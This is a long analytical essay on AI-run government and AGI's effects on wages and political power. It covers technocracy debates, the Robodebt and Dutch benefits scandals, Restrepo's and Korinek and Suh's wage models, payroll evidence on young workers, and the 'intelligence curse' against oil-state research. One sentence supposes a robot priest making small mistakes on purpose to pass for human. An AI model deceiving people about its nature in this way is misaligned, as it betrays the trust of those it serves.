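In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl admitted that he had misunderstood some of the people he criticised. He designs auctions and voting systems himself, and said the essay was partly self-criticism. But he rejected two of Alexander's examples. Activists had campaigned for decades before the courts desegregated schools, and Taiwan, which he thought had handled Covid best, owed part of its success to Audrey Tang, a minister who had turned away from Silicon Valley's way of thinking. He also objected to people calling their procedure a "mechanism"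 to claim that their reasoning is uniquely unbiased.

Alexander is right that Weyl's historical examples don't test his definition of technocracy. But neither writer counted all the cases, since Weyl collected failures and Alexander successes. Desegregation supports both of them, because judges overruled local majorities after people outside the legal elite had forced them to take up the issue.

Advanced AI undermines both positions. Weyl complained that experts hear the public only through votes, clicks and surveys, but a language model can process a complaint in a person's own words. Alexander trusted rules because anyone can inspect them, which is true of a short program that draws districts but hardly true of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

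### Predicting people, and simplifying them

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubted that experts could predict behaviour well enough to govern by it. *Architects and Engineers* (Moore, 2021) lists four things Friedman thought a technocrat must know: which problems are real and significant, what causes them, what would solve them, and what the solutions would cost and what side effects they would have. The last three depend on how people will behave, which depends on what they believe. Suppose a government pays parents when their children attend school. An economist who looks only at the incentive expects attendance to rise, but parents who suspect a trap may keep their children at home. Friedman called the experts' condition "radical ignorance" because they don't realise they lack this knowledge.

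Friedman's criticism applies equally to voters who think social problems have obvious solutions, so it gives no reason to prefer them to experts. He called Donald Trump the "technocrat-in-chief". Moore finds this use of the term too broad, since it makes almost all modern politics technocratic. He also says that experts would still have to design Friedman's alternative, a system in which people can leave arrangements that fail them.

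A machine trained on millions of conversations might well predict the suspicious parents better than an economist. But people change their behaviour once they know what a policy rewards, which is part of what went wrong with inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. A company that uses a capable AI to find loopholes will be much harder to predict than one that doesn't. The government's advantage therefore depends on how much better its machine is than everyone else's.

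Farrell and Shalizi criticise AI government on different grounds. They treat AI as a social technology that, like a market or a bureaucracy, handles a complicated society by discarding most of the detail. Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how.

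AI models also discard detail, because training for good average performance sacrifices some accuracy in rare cases. An official who meets an unusual case may rethink the rule, while a program applies the one it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. A model that summarises thousands of public comments on a regulation will find the common themes but may miss a single letter with new information.

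People whose lives leave few records have the most to lose. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) consider informal workers and small producers in Latin America, Africa and South Asia. If AI systems allocate credit and insurance according to what they can verify, a street trader without records gets neither, and so never builds the records she would need. The argument is conceptual and the paper doesn't test it, but the process is easy to imagine.

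Better models could resolve much of this. The trade-off between common and rare cases holds for a given model and amount of data, and a more capable model may handle both better than a tired official. Farrell and Shalizi's stronger argument is that nobody can optimise a choice between aims that have no common measure. Officials at an American relief agency of the 1930s had to choose between spending to revive the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. With more data, they would have known the effects of each choice, but they would still have had to decide how much recovery justified leaving people hungry for a winter, which is the problem of V again.

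### Why being right may not be enough

Even if the machine overcame all these difficulties and were always right, including about values, the philosopher David Estlund would deny that it, or whoever directs it, has a right to rule.

The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians divides the argument for epistocracy into three claims: political questions have true answers, some people know those answers better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" To get from knowledge to authority, the epistocrat needs a further premise, such as that whoever knows best may force everyone else to comply. That premise would let Catholics impose their laws on everyone if Catholicism were true, and any church with enough power could act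 on it once it believed its own doctrine. Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can justify authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept that claim.

This also answers Plato's comparison with the physician. Patients agree to treatment and can refuse it. But Estlund observes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people have never consented to the government that rules them.

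The economist Bryan Caplan, debating Estlund, pointed out that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) and accepted that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that "because I know best" makes them so. Caplan replied on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" still seems a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that the test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy.

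An infallible machine would weaken Estlund's position but also clarify it. As Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen reads him in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, the argument relies on reasonable people being able to dispute who the experts are. After fifty years of perfect public forecasts, they would find the machine's expertise harder to dispute, at least on factual questions. They could still dispute whether it was right about values, because no event would prove that it was. It would also still be a fallacy to infer a right to rule from the machine's expertise, just as a dietitian's expertise doesn't give them the right to control what their clients eat.

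Daniel Viehoff suggests another reply in *Authority and Expertise*. He holds that an expert's authority is justified only when it makes up for the failings of the person who obeys, and that it can't do this if obeying the expert raises very similar problems. A citizen who can't judge a tax law may be no better at judging whether someone has tampered with the machine that wrote it.

The legal scholar John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to computers. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in government. Such a system may leave people formally in charge. His argument has two premises:

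1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

So this reliance threatens legitimacy. Danaher worries less about secrecy than about systems that nobody could understand even with full access. In some Amazon warehouses, a program stores goods wherever it finds shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know why the system exists, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that governments will gradually end up in the same position as they add one useful program after another.

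Danaher's objection applies even if the machine is always right. Suppose a woman loses a disability benefit and the decision is correct. If nobody can tell her the reasons, she can't check them, argue that the rule is unjust, or distinguish her case from a mistake, so she can only obey. Danaher thinks it is not enough for her to know that the system generally gets good results.

A defender of good outcomes would reply that people already live under rules they can't understand. Few patients know how regulators approve a drug, but patients are better off for the regulators' work. Danaher grants that such deference is common but doesn't think it worth preserving if people could avoid it. A harder case for him is an opaque system that would prevent 10,000 deaths a year that no explainable system could prevent. The defender can ask how many of those people should die so that the rest can understand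 the decision. Danaher doesn't claim that understanding always outweighs better outcomes. He admits that algorithms could catch more tax evaders and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, and he wants to weigh these gains against the loss of understanding.

The defender's answer is strong for dispatching ambulances, where nearly everyone agrees on the aim. It is much weaker for setting prison sentences, because the person being punished is owed a reason, and weaker still for choosing a society's aims.

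Danaher doubts that human review solves the problem, since only experts could review such systems and they would become a new elite. Giving every citizen a personal AI adviser would make citizens depend on whoever built the advisers, but it would also weaken the case for epistocracy. Brennan's argument rests on a gap in competence between voters and better-informed rulers. If voters can consult the same machine as ministers, much of that gap disappears, at least for voters who use it. The machine could then advise while the electorate kept the right to ignore or replace it.

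### Automated government so far

Governments have already automated decisions with much simpler systems. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often took annual income from tax records and divided it by 26. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money, and would then have to prove otherwise. In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful.

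In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud over childcare benefits, and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from a family. One cause was that officials read the law as requiring full repayment for small errors. Another was a model that the authority used from 2013 to score applications for risk. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted foreign nationality against applicants. Officials checked the high-scoring applications by hand, but had no information about why the model had chosen them. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

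Albania went further, at least in name. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama remained legally responsible for it. When Diella was appointed, the government did not explain what human oversight it would have or how it would resist manipulation. Its title does not show that it governs, and whoever configures it could still favour a bidder.

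Some Americans were ready to act before any suitable machine existed. Farrell and Shalizi report that one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of the jobs unnecessary.

Robodebt provides almost no evidence of how well an advanced AI could forecast the effects of policy, because it failed at a sum that any clerk could have corrected, and a far more capable system would probably not repeat the mistake. The two scandals are better evidence about the institutions. Officials who wanted to recover money discounted warnings and made citizens prove their innocence, and a better machine would not remove their motive for doing so.

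Greater accuracy could make the remaining errors harder to correct. If a system decides a million cases and gets 20 per cent wrong, 200,000 people are wronged, enough for courts and newspapers to notice. If it gets only 0.1 per cent wrong, 1,000 are. But if one in a hundred of the people judged correctly also complains, those 1,000 will be competing for attention with about 10,000 people who have no case, and an official who assumes the machine was right will usually be correct.

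## Will any work still need people, and what will it pay?

A government could leave every decision to machines while its citizens went on working for a living. The critics' fourth premise denies that most of them could, since machines would do the same work for less. People who say this may mean that jobs will vanish, that wages will fall, or that labour's share of income will fall, and they often slide from one to another. If people work L hours in total at an average wage of w, and national income is Y, the labour share is

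wL / Y.

Suppose AI raises an economy's income from 100 to 1,000 and workers' total earnings from 60 to 90, and everyone keeps their job. Average pay rises by half, but the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 9. The workers can still earn a living, but the owners of the machines are now vastly richer and may have less reason to listen to them.

Wages can also fall without any loss of jobs, for example if clerks accept half their old pay to keep working. Economists' models of AI mostly assume that wages can fall until everyone who wants work has it, so harm to workers appears in them as low pay. In a country with a minimum wage, or with benefits that pay more than the available jobs, the same harm would appear as unemployment.

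### An economy that runs on compute

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes AGI for granted and works out what people would earn. He wrote the chapter for a volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), and discloses that he sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. He assumes that enough compute can do any kind of work, with robots where the work is physical, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work,

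X = L + Q/α,

where X is the amount of work done, L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute it takes to do what a person does in an hour. If an hour of translation takes 5 units of compute, then ten hours from translators and 50 units of compute produce twenty hours' worth of translation.

Restrepo separates the work that growth depends on from the work it can do without. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more hour of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of likely bottlenecks include food, energy, transport, science and defence. He counts crafts, literature, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as supplementary.

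Machines end up doing at least part of the work in every bottleneck. Suppose they did everything except run the power grid. The rest of the economy would keep growing while the number of grid engineers stayed the same, so an extra hour of an engineer's time would become more and more valuable. Eventually that hour would be worth more than the compute that could replace it, and some firm would automate the work. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so people may keep some of it permanently.

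In the simplest case, all work is a bottleneck. Let Q now stand for all the compute in the economy, and E for the compute it would take to replace the whole workforce. Once machines can do some of everything, an hour of human work is worth exactly the compute it frees for other uses, so people and computers simply add up:

Y = A(Q + E),

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker does best to sell whichever of her skills takes the most compute to copy. If that skill takes α units an hour, competition sets her hourly wage at

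w = Aα.

All workers together earn AE, and dividing this by Y gives the labour share:

E / (Q + E).

E stays fixed while Q grows. If E is 100 units, the labour share is 50 per cent when the economy has 100 units of compute, 10 per cent when it has 900, and 1 per cent when it has 9,900. Workers earn the same amount throughout, while the rest of the economy grows. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than Aα, because at any higher wage their employers would switch to compute.

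In Restrepo's model, people keep their jobs, but their wages eventually stop growing and their share of income goes to zero. This could take a long time. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers, based on a 2023 count, could perform about 10²¹, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold. But a machine may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, and then people's share of income would collapse much sooner.

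### The ceiling on a wage

Suppose the compute that does an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $40, and the machine does it equally well. No employer who cares only about cost will pay her more than $40 an hour. If the cost halves each year, the ceiling after t years is

40 × (1/2)ᵗ dollars.

It falls to $20 after one year, $10 after two, $5 after three and $1.25 after five. A bookkeeper who earns $25 an hour would notice nothing for about eight months. After that she would have to take a pay cut or find other work.

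This calculation assumes that the compute has no more valuable use. Suppose it could earn $200 designing drugs. A firm that uses it for bookkeeping gives up that $200, so hiring the bookkeeper is cheaper at any wage below $200, and the ceiling on her wage rises from $40 to $200. This is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which economists normally use to explain trade. A country that is better than its neighbour at making everything still gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. On this reasoning, people can find work even if machines are better at everything.

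The protection lasts only while compute stays scarce. When compute that costs $40 to supply sells for $200, investors build more data centres. As these open, the drug designers get all the compute they can use at that price, the price falls towards $40, and the ceiling on the bookkeeper's wage falls with it. Better algorithms would also lower that ceiling, even if nobody built more data centres. If bookkeeping takes half as much compute each year, the compute that replaces an hour of her work could earn only $100 elsewhere after one year, and $6.25 after five.

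Restrepo adds that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. A large country trading with a small one may keep making both goods, in which case its own costs set the prices at which they trade, and people would be the small country in this comparison. In his model the ceiling eventually stops falling, because he assumes that α and A both settle above zero, but nothing in the model ensures that a person can live on the result.

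### Would workers be poorer than today?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work there as people used to, and earn the old wages. In a competitive economy no such rearrangement can raise output, so total wages in the economy with AGI must be at least as high as the old ones.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because it concerns only the total, so some people could lose everything while others gained. It also compares the future with an economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers earn more because they work with machines. And Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if production also needs some other scarce resource, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the automated economy for it. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land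 and energy, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But many people own no land, and higher rents would make them poorer.

Wages do collapse in some versions of the model that Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation each takes. Machines master the easy tasks first and the frontier then moves up. The tasks complement one another, so having more of one does not make up for having too little of another. If machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks, and the economy has K units of capital and L of labour, workers earn more than the machines that could replace them only while

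K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker. At that level, workers keep this premium until machines can do about 82 per cent of tasks. Beyond that point, too many people compete for the remaining tasks, and some have to do work that machines also do, for no more than it costs to use a machine. Saving can postpone this by adding capital, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh modelled this under four assumptions about how hard the remaining tasks are.

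| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
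| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as capital catches up |

On Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage is about 1.40. Full automation cuts it to 0.50, a loss of almost two thirds, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. This does not contradict Restrepo. In Korinek and Suh's model, 0.50 is also what a worker would earn with no machines at all, so AGI removes everything that machines had added to wages. A worker who moved to a zone without AGI would still need tools, and would have to rent them at the price the automated economy pays.

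In one extension of the model, machines also speed up research, which makes labour and capital more productive, and wages can start rising again after the collapse. In another, production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, which holds wages down even under business as usual. If minerals take a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years. Future wages may therefore depend more on whether the economy runs short of something machines can't make than on how capable the machines are.

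### What happened to the horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers facing computers with horses facing tractors. America had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, and they always had a comparative advantage in some work, meaning the work at which they fell least short of an engine. This did not save them, because a horse needs pasture, oats and a stable, and farmers stopped breeding horses when their work no longer paid for these.

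A wage has to cover food, housing and energy. If data centre owners bid up the price of land and electricity, people with jobs may no longer earn enough to live on. Employers also pay for things besides the wage, such as supervision and insurance. If a person makes more mistakes than the machine or slows it down, employing them could lose the firm money even at a wage of zero.

Human versatility, the usual reply to the comparison with horses, does not help against AGI, which by definition can do new jobs too. Versatility does explain the last two centuries well, since horses were used mostly for their muscle, whereas people who left the farm could work in factories and then in offices. Korinek and Suh make a similar point about new occupations. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new job, but it combines old abilities, such as stating what one wants and judging the answer, so a machine with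 those abilities can do it too.

A better reply is that people, unlike horses, own land, houses, savings and shares, and many of them vote, so they may have an income even if their work earns little. This rebuts the claim that people would starve, but not the claim that nobody would need their work. The comparison also leaves out the horses that still work. Most horses in rich countries now work in riding, racing and shows, because the customers want a horse and would not accept a machine instead.

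### Work that people want from people

People may also want a person to nurse them, sing to them or judge them, even when a machine could do it better. Restrepo doubts that this preference is unlimited. He asks who would still insist on a human therapist if an AI equalled the best in the world, knew its patient thoroughly and was available at any hour, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch. He treats the human touch as something that enough extra compute could make up for, so it raises the ceiling on a nurse's wage but does not remove that ceiling.

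His medical example works because parents want the child to recover and care little about how. The same reasoning applies less well to chess tournaments. Engines have beaten the best players for decades, but spectators still follow human champions because they want to see what a person can do. For such work α may be infinite, which Restrepo's first assumption rules out.

Korinek and Suh allow for this with what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society may reserve for people even after machines can do them. Under their equations and starting values, if law or custom reserved a tenth of all tasks for people forever and machines did the rest, wages would eventually settle at nearly ten times their starting level, because the human tasks would become more valuable as machine-made goods became more plentiful.

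That result depends on tasks complementing one another, so that no quantity of machine-made goods can replace the human part. In Restrepo's terms, human services are then a bottleneck that nobody can automate. If human services are supplementary instead, a family whose income rises tenfold might buy a few more theatre tickets and spend the rest on other things, and actors' pay would grow more slowly than the economy. Neither model can show which is true, because the answer depends on the tastes of people much richer than anyone now choosing between a human nurse and a machine.

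Demand for human work would not have to be very large to maintain today's earnings. In the economy whose income rises from 100 to 1,000, workers who used to earn 60 would still earn 60 if 6 per cent of all income went to human work, and 90 if 9 per cent did. People who provide such services would also buy them from one another, so the money need not all come from the owners of machines. But if a few thousand families own nearly everything, the hours in the day will limit how much nursing and how many concerts they pay for, though perhaps not how many servants they employ.

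The kinds of work also differ in how many people they employ. Care needs many people, because one nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. A singer can reach millions with one recording, so a strong preference for human music might make a few singers rich and leave most with nothing. Representation matters a great deal to the people represented, but a country needs only a few hundred legislators. It needs more jurors, but they serve only briefly.

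Some of these preferences for human workers could also weaken. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI judges proved much fairer than human judges, it would be hard to defend letting humans rule on people's liberty. A robot priest might even make small mistakes on purpose to pass for human. A market for human work would then need a way to prove that a human had done it.

### What has happened to jobs so far

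The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle affect, and compared each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

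They found no general loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people in the exposed occupations therefore had about 19 per cent fewer jobs than if they had matched that growth, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

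Employers did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay trends hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the data exclude bonuses and shares. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn on the job, which would explain why beginners suffer first. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

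AI is only one possible cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed when an earlier version of the study put the decline at 16 per cent. One rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, which began in March 2022, made firms everywhere more cautious about hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. This only partly answers the objection, because their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked, which supports their case.

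Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming attributes much of graduates' difficulty finding work to it, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The article also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers exposed to AI also fell behind in jobs that can't be done from home, and that adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only to about 15 points. But they acknowledge that other researchers, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much more of the pattern.

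Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) adds that these graduates spent part of their school or college years in the pandemic and may have learned less. The Stanford result is most sensitive to adjusting for education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points, and in a second sample it fell to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. They point out that language models are best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so this adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, though the data cannot show how much.

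Neither AI nor a return to normal after the pandemic easily explains the whole decline. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. A return to normal would account for the first 13 points of the fall but not the other 17. But 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* reports that the Stanford team has since acknowledged that AI's effects may have become meaningful only in 2024, in which case something else caused the earlier part of the decline. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted in the same article, calls the research as a whole "collectively inconclusive."

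The payroll firms may also be unrepresentative, since they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* questions whether AI is driving the weakness at all, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

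Surveys of businesses also suggest that AI had little to do with the early decline. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which just 3.7 per cent of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in the eight months to August 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. The survey's wording has changed, so the comparison with 2023 is rough. Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers, and by some estimates nearly half of employed Americans use it. A firm that has not adopted AI could still have stopped hiring beginners because it expected to need fewer of them, but that would be hard to detect.

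None of this amounts to superfluity, because most people's work still earns what it did and total employment has grown. The payroll data are consistent with early displacement of people trying to enter exposed occupations. The gap has kept widening, which makes a purely temporary cause less likely, but nobody has yet shown that AI is responsible.

Steady employment today does not refute the models either, because in Korinek and Suh's equations wages rise with automation before they fall. In one of their illustrations, with plenty of capital and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 per cent of the work. Up to that point, workers would have excellent evidence that automation was good for them. Wages then drop by about 85 per cent as machines learn to do the next tenth or so of the work.

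## Would people who are not needed keep political power?

Even if wages collapsed, people in a democracy could vote to tax the owners of the machines and live on the proceeds. The critics' fifth premise implies that this would not last, because rulers who no longer need people's work, taxes or obedience would have little reason to share power or income with them.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the fullest case for this premise. They start from the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource and not on taxing its people's work. Many oil states have neglected their people, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI to do the same. Their argument has five steps:

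1. AI replaces workers, beginning with new recruits and ending with senior managers.
2. Governments and companies come to get their revenue from AI and not from people's work.
3. They therefore gain less from having educated and healthy people.
4. They spend less on schools, hospitals and salaries.
5. People with no economic importance lose their bargaining power, and with it their political voice.

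The first three steps are economic, and the wage models give them some support. The last two are political, because somebody has to decide to stop spending. A finance minister who learns that schools no longer pay for themselves may still fund them because voters want them. Governments already pay for hospices, which bring in no future taxes.

Drago and Laine answer people who expect some jobs to stay human by arguing that parents may always want a human teacher, but a state will have no incentive to fund schools. This argument overlooks half of their own account of incentives. The Intelligence Curse says that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can remove their rulers by voting or credibly threatening revolt. AGI would directly remove only the financial reason. A parent who earns nothing can still vote against a government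 that closes the local school, so Drago and Laine also need to explain why votes would stop mattering.

### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory tries to explain when rulers spend money on everyone. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed it with two colleagues and set out a later version in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008). The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy this may be about half the voters, and in a military dictatorship a few generals. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to keep power and, after that, to control as much of the government's money as they can.

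A leader can spend on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, which go only to his supporters. If he provides g units of public goods at a price of p each, and gives z units of private goods to each of W supporters, he spends

pg + Wz.

One more unit of private goods for each supporter costs him W, so favours become more expensive as the coalition grows.

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100, and a public project that costs all of it is worth 3 to every person in the country. If he needs 50 supporters, he could pay each of them only 2, so they prefer the project. If he needs 5, he could pay each of them 20, so they prefer the money. The change comes between 33 supporters, who could get just over 3 each, and 34, who could get just under. Neither ruler has to be kinder than the other. (A real ruler would try to pay only enough to stop his supporters defecting to a rival, as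 Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains, and keep the rest.)

Public goods can also pay for themselves. Suppose the project is a school system whose pupils will later pay T in extra taxes, which the ruler can hand to his W supporters. If we ignore the delay, the schools are worth 3 + T/W to each supporter.

| What each supporter gets | Ruler who needs 5 | Ruler who needs 50 |
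|---|---|---|
| Private favours | 20 | 2 |
| Schools that bring back 90 in taxes | 21 | 4.8 |
| Schools that bring back nothing | 3 | 3 |

In a simple example of the intelligence curse, the dictator in the middle column builds schools while educated workers pay enough tax, and stops once machines do the work. The ruler who needs 50 supporters builds schools either way. If the theory is right, losing the tax revenue from people's work would be terrible for a dictator's subjects but much less dangerous for the citizens of a democracy, as long as its leaders still needed half the voters.

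Leaders would rather depend on fewer supporters. Those supporters usually resist shrinking the coalition, since any of them might be dropped, but a leader can still do it quickly. In July 1979, six days after taking over Iraq's presidency, Saddam Hussein gathered the country's leading officials, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters. Guards led them away, the officials who remained cheered, and the government later executed 22 of the accused.

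Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that revenue from oil or foreign aid makes relying on a small coalition more tempting for a leader, because he can keep more of the money. The revenue also changes how he responds to the threat of revolution. A free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive, but they also help people organise against the government. A threatened ruler can win people over with more public goods, or take away the ones that help them organise. Taking them away damages the economy, which matters less to a ruler who doesn't depend on taxing it. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical tests, governments under revolutionary pressure became more authoritarian if they had such revenue and more democratic if they did not.

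Other political scientists have challenged some of the statistics behind the theory. Testing it also requires deciding what counts as a private good, which isn't always obvious. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, report that districts with small winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, while districts with large ones got better access to health care and electricity. This fits the theory only if roads count as a private good and electricity as a public one.

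### What oil did to governments

Oil is the nearest thing to a test of the intelligence curse, because it lets a government grow rich without its people's work. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), a review of the research, the political scientist Michael Ross found no country with a high income from oil and gas that had successfully become democratic since 1960. In one analysis he cites, which combined 246 estimates from 29 studies, oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Ross thinks the best-supported finding is the narrower one that oil helps existing autocracies survive.

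Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that most studies covered only a few decades and compared countries that differed in many other ways. Something in a country's history might make it both dependent on oil and undemocratic. They instead followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy. They judged that only eight of the 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered a resource curse.

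In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries without a comparison group. Most of the 53 had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had become more democratic still. Very few countries produced much oil before the middle of the twentieth century, so most of the two centuries of data were of little use for studying its effects. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

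Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and rulers could then use the profits to lower taxes and hand out favours. The explanation fits the dates well, though many other things changed in the same decade. Most of the richest oil autocracies are also in the Middle East and North Africa, so the region's own history may explain part of the pattern. But Ross also counts Russia, Angola and Gabon among the oil-rich countries that never became democratic, which suggests that regional history doesn't explain all of it.

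This is fairly good evidence that a dictator with an independent income is harder to remove. The evidence is mixed on whether such an income would destroy an existing democracy, which is what citizens of a rich democracy need to know. Ross reports that some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable and others find no such effect. His own work finds that oil can help bring down democracies in poor and middle-income countries. The question is hard to settle because few democracies have a lot of oil. Studies of local government in Brazil found that windfalls from the central government brought more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. Oil windfalls also helped sitting mayors win re-election, but only in the short run. The money did not end elections in any of these places.

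Norway is the best-known success. The Intelligence Curse puts its oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, with honest officials and an attentive press. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions saved Norway and doubt that many countries could build similar ones in time. That worry is reasonable for countries that lack such institutions, but the countries most likely to build AGI first include some that already have them, as well as China, which is not a democracy.

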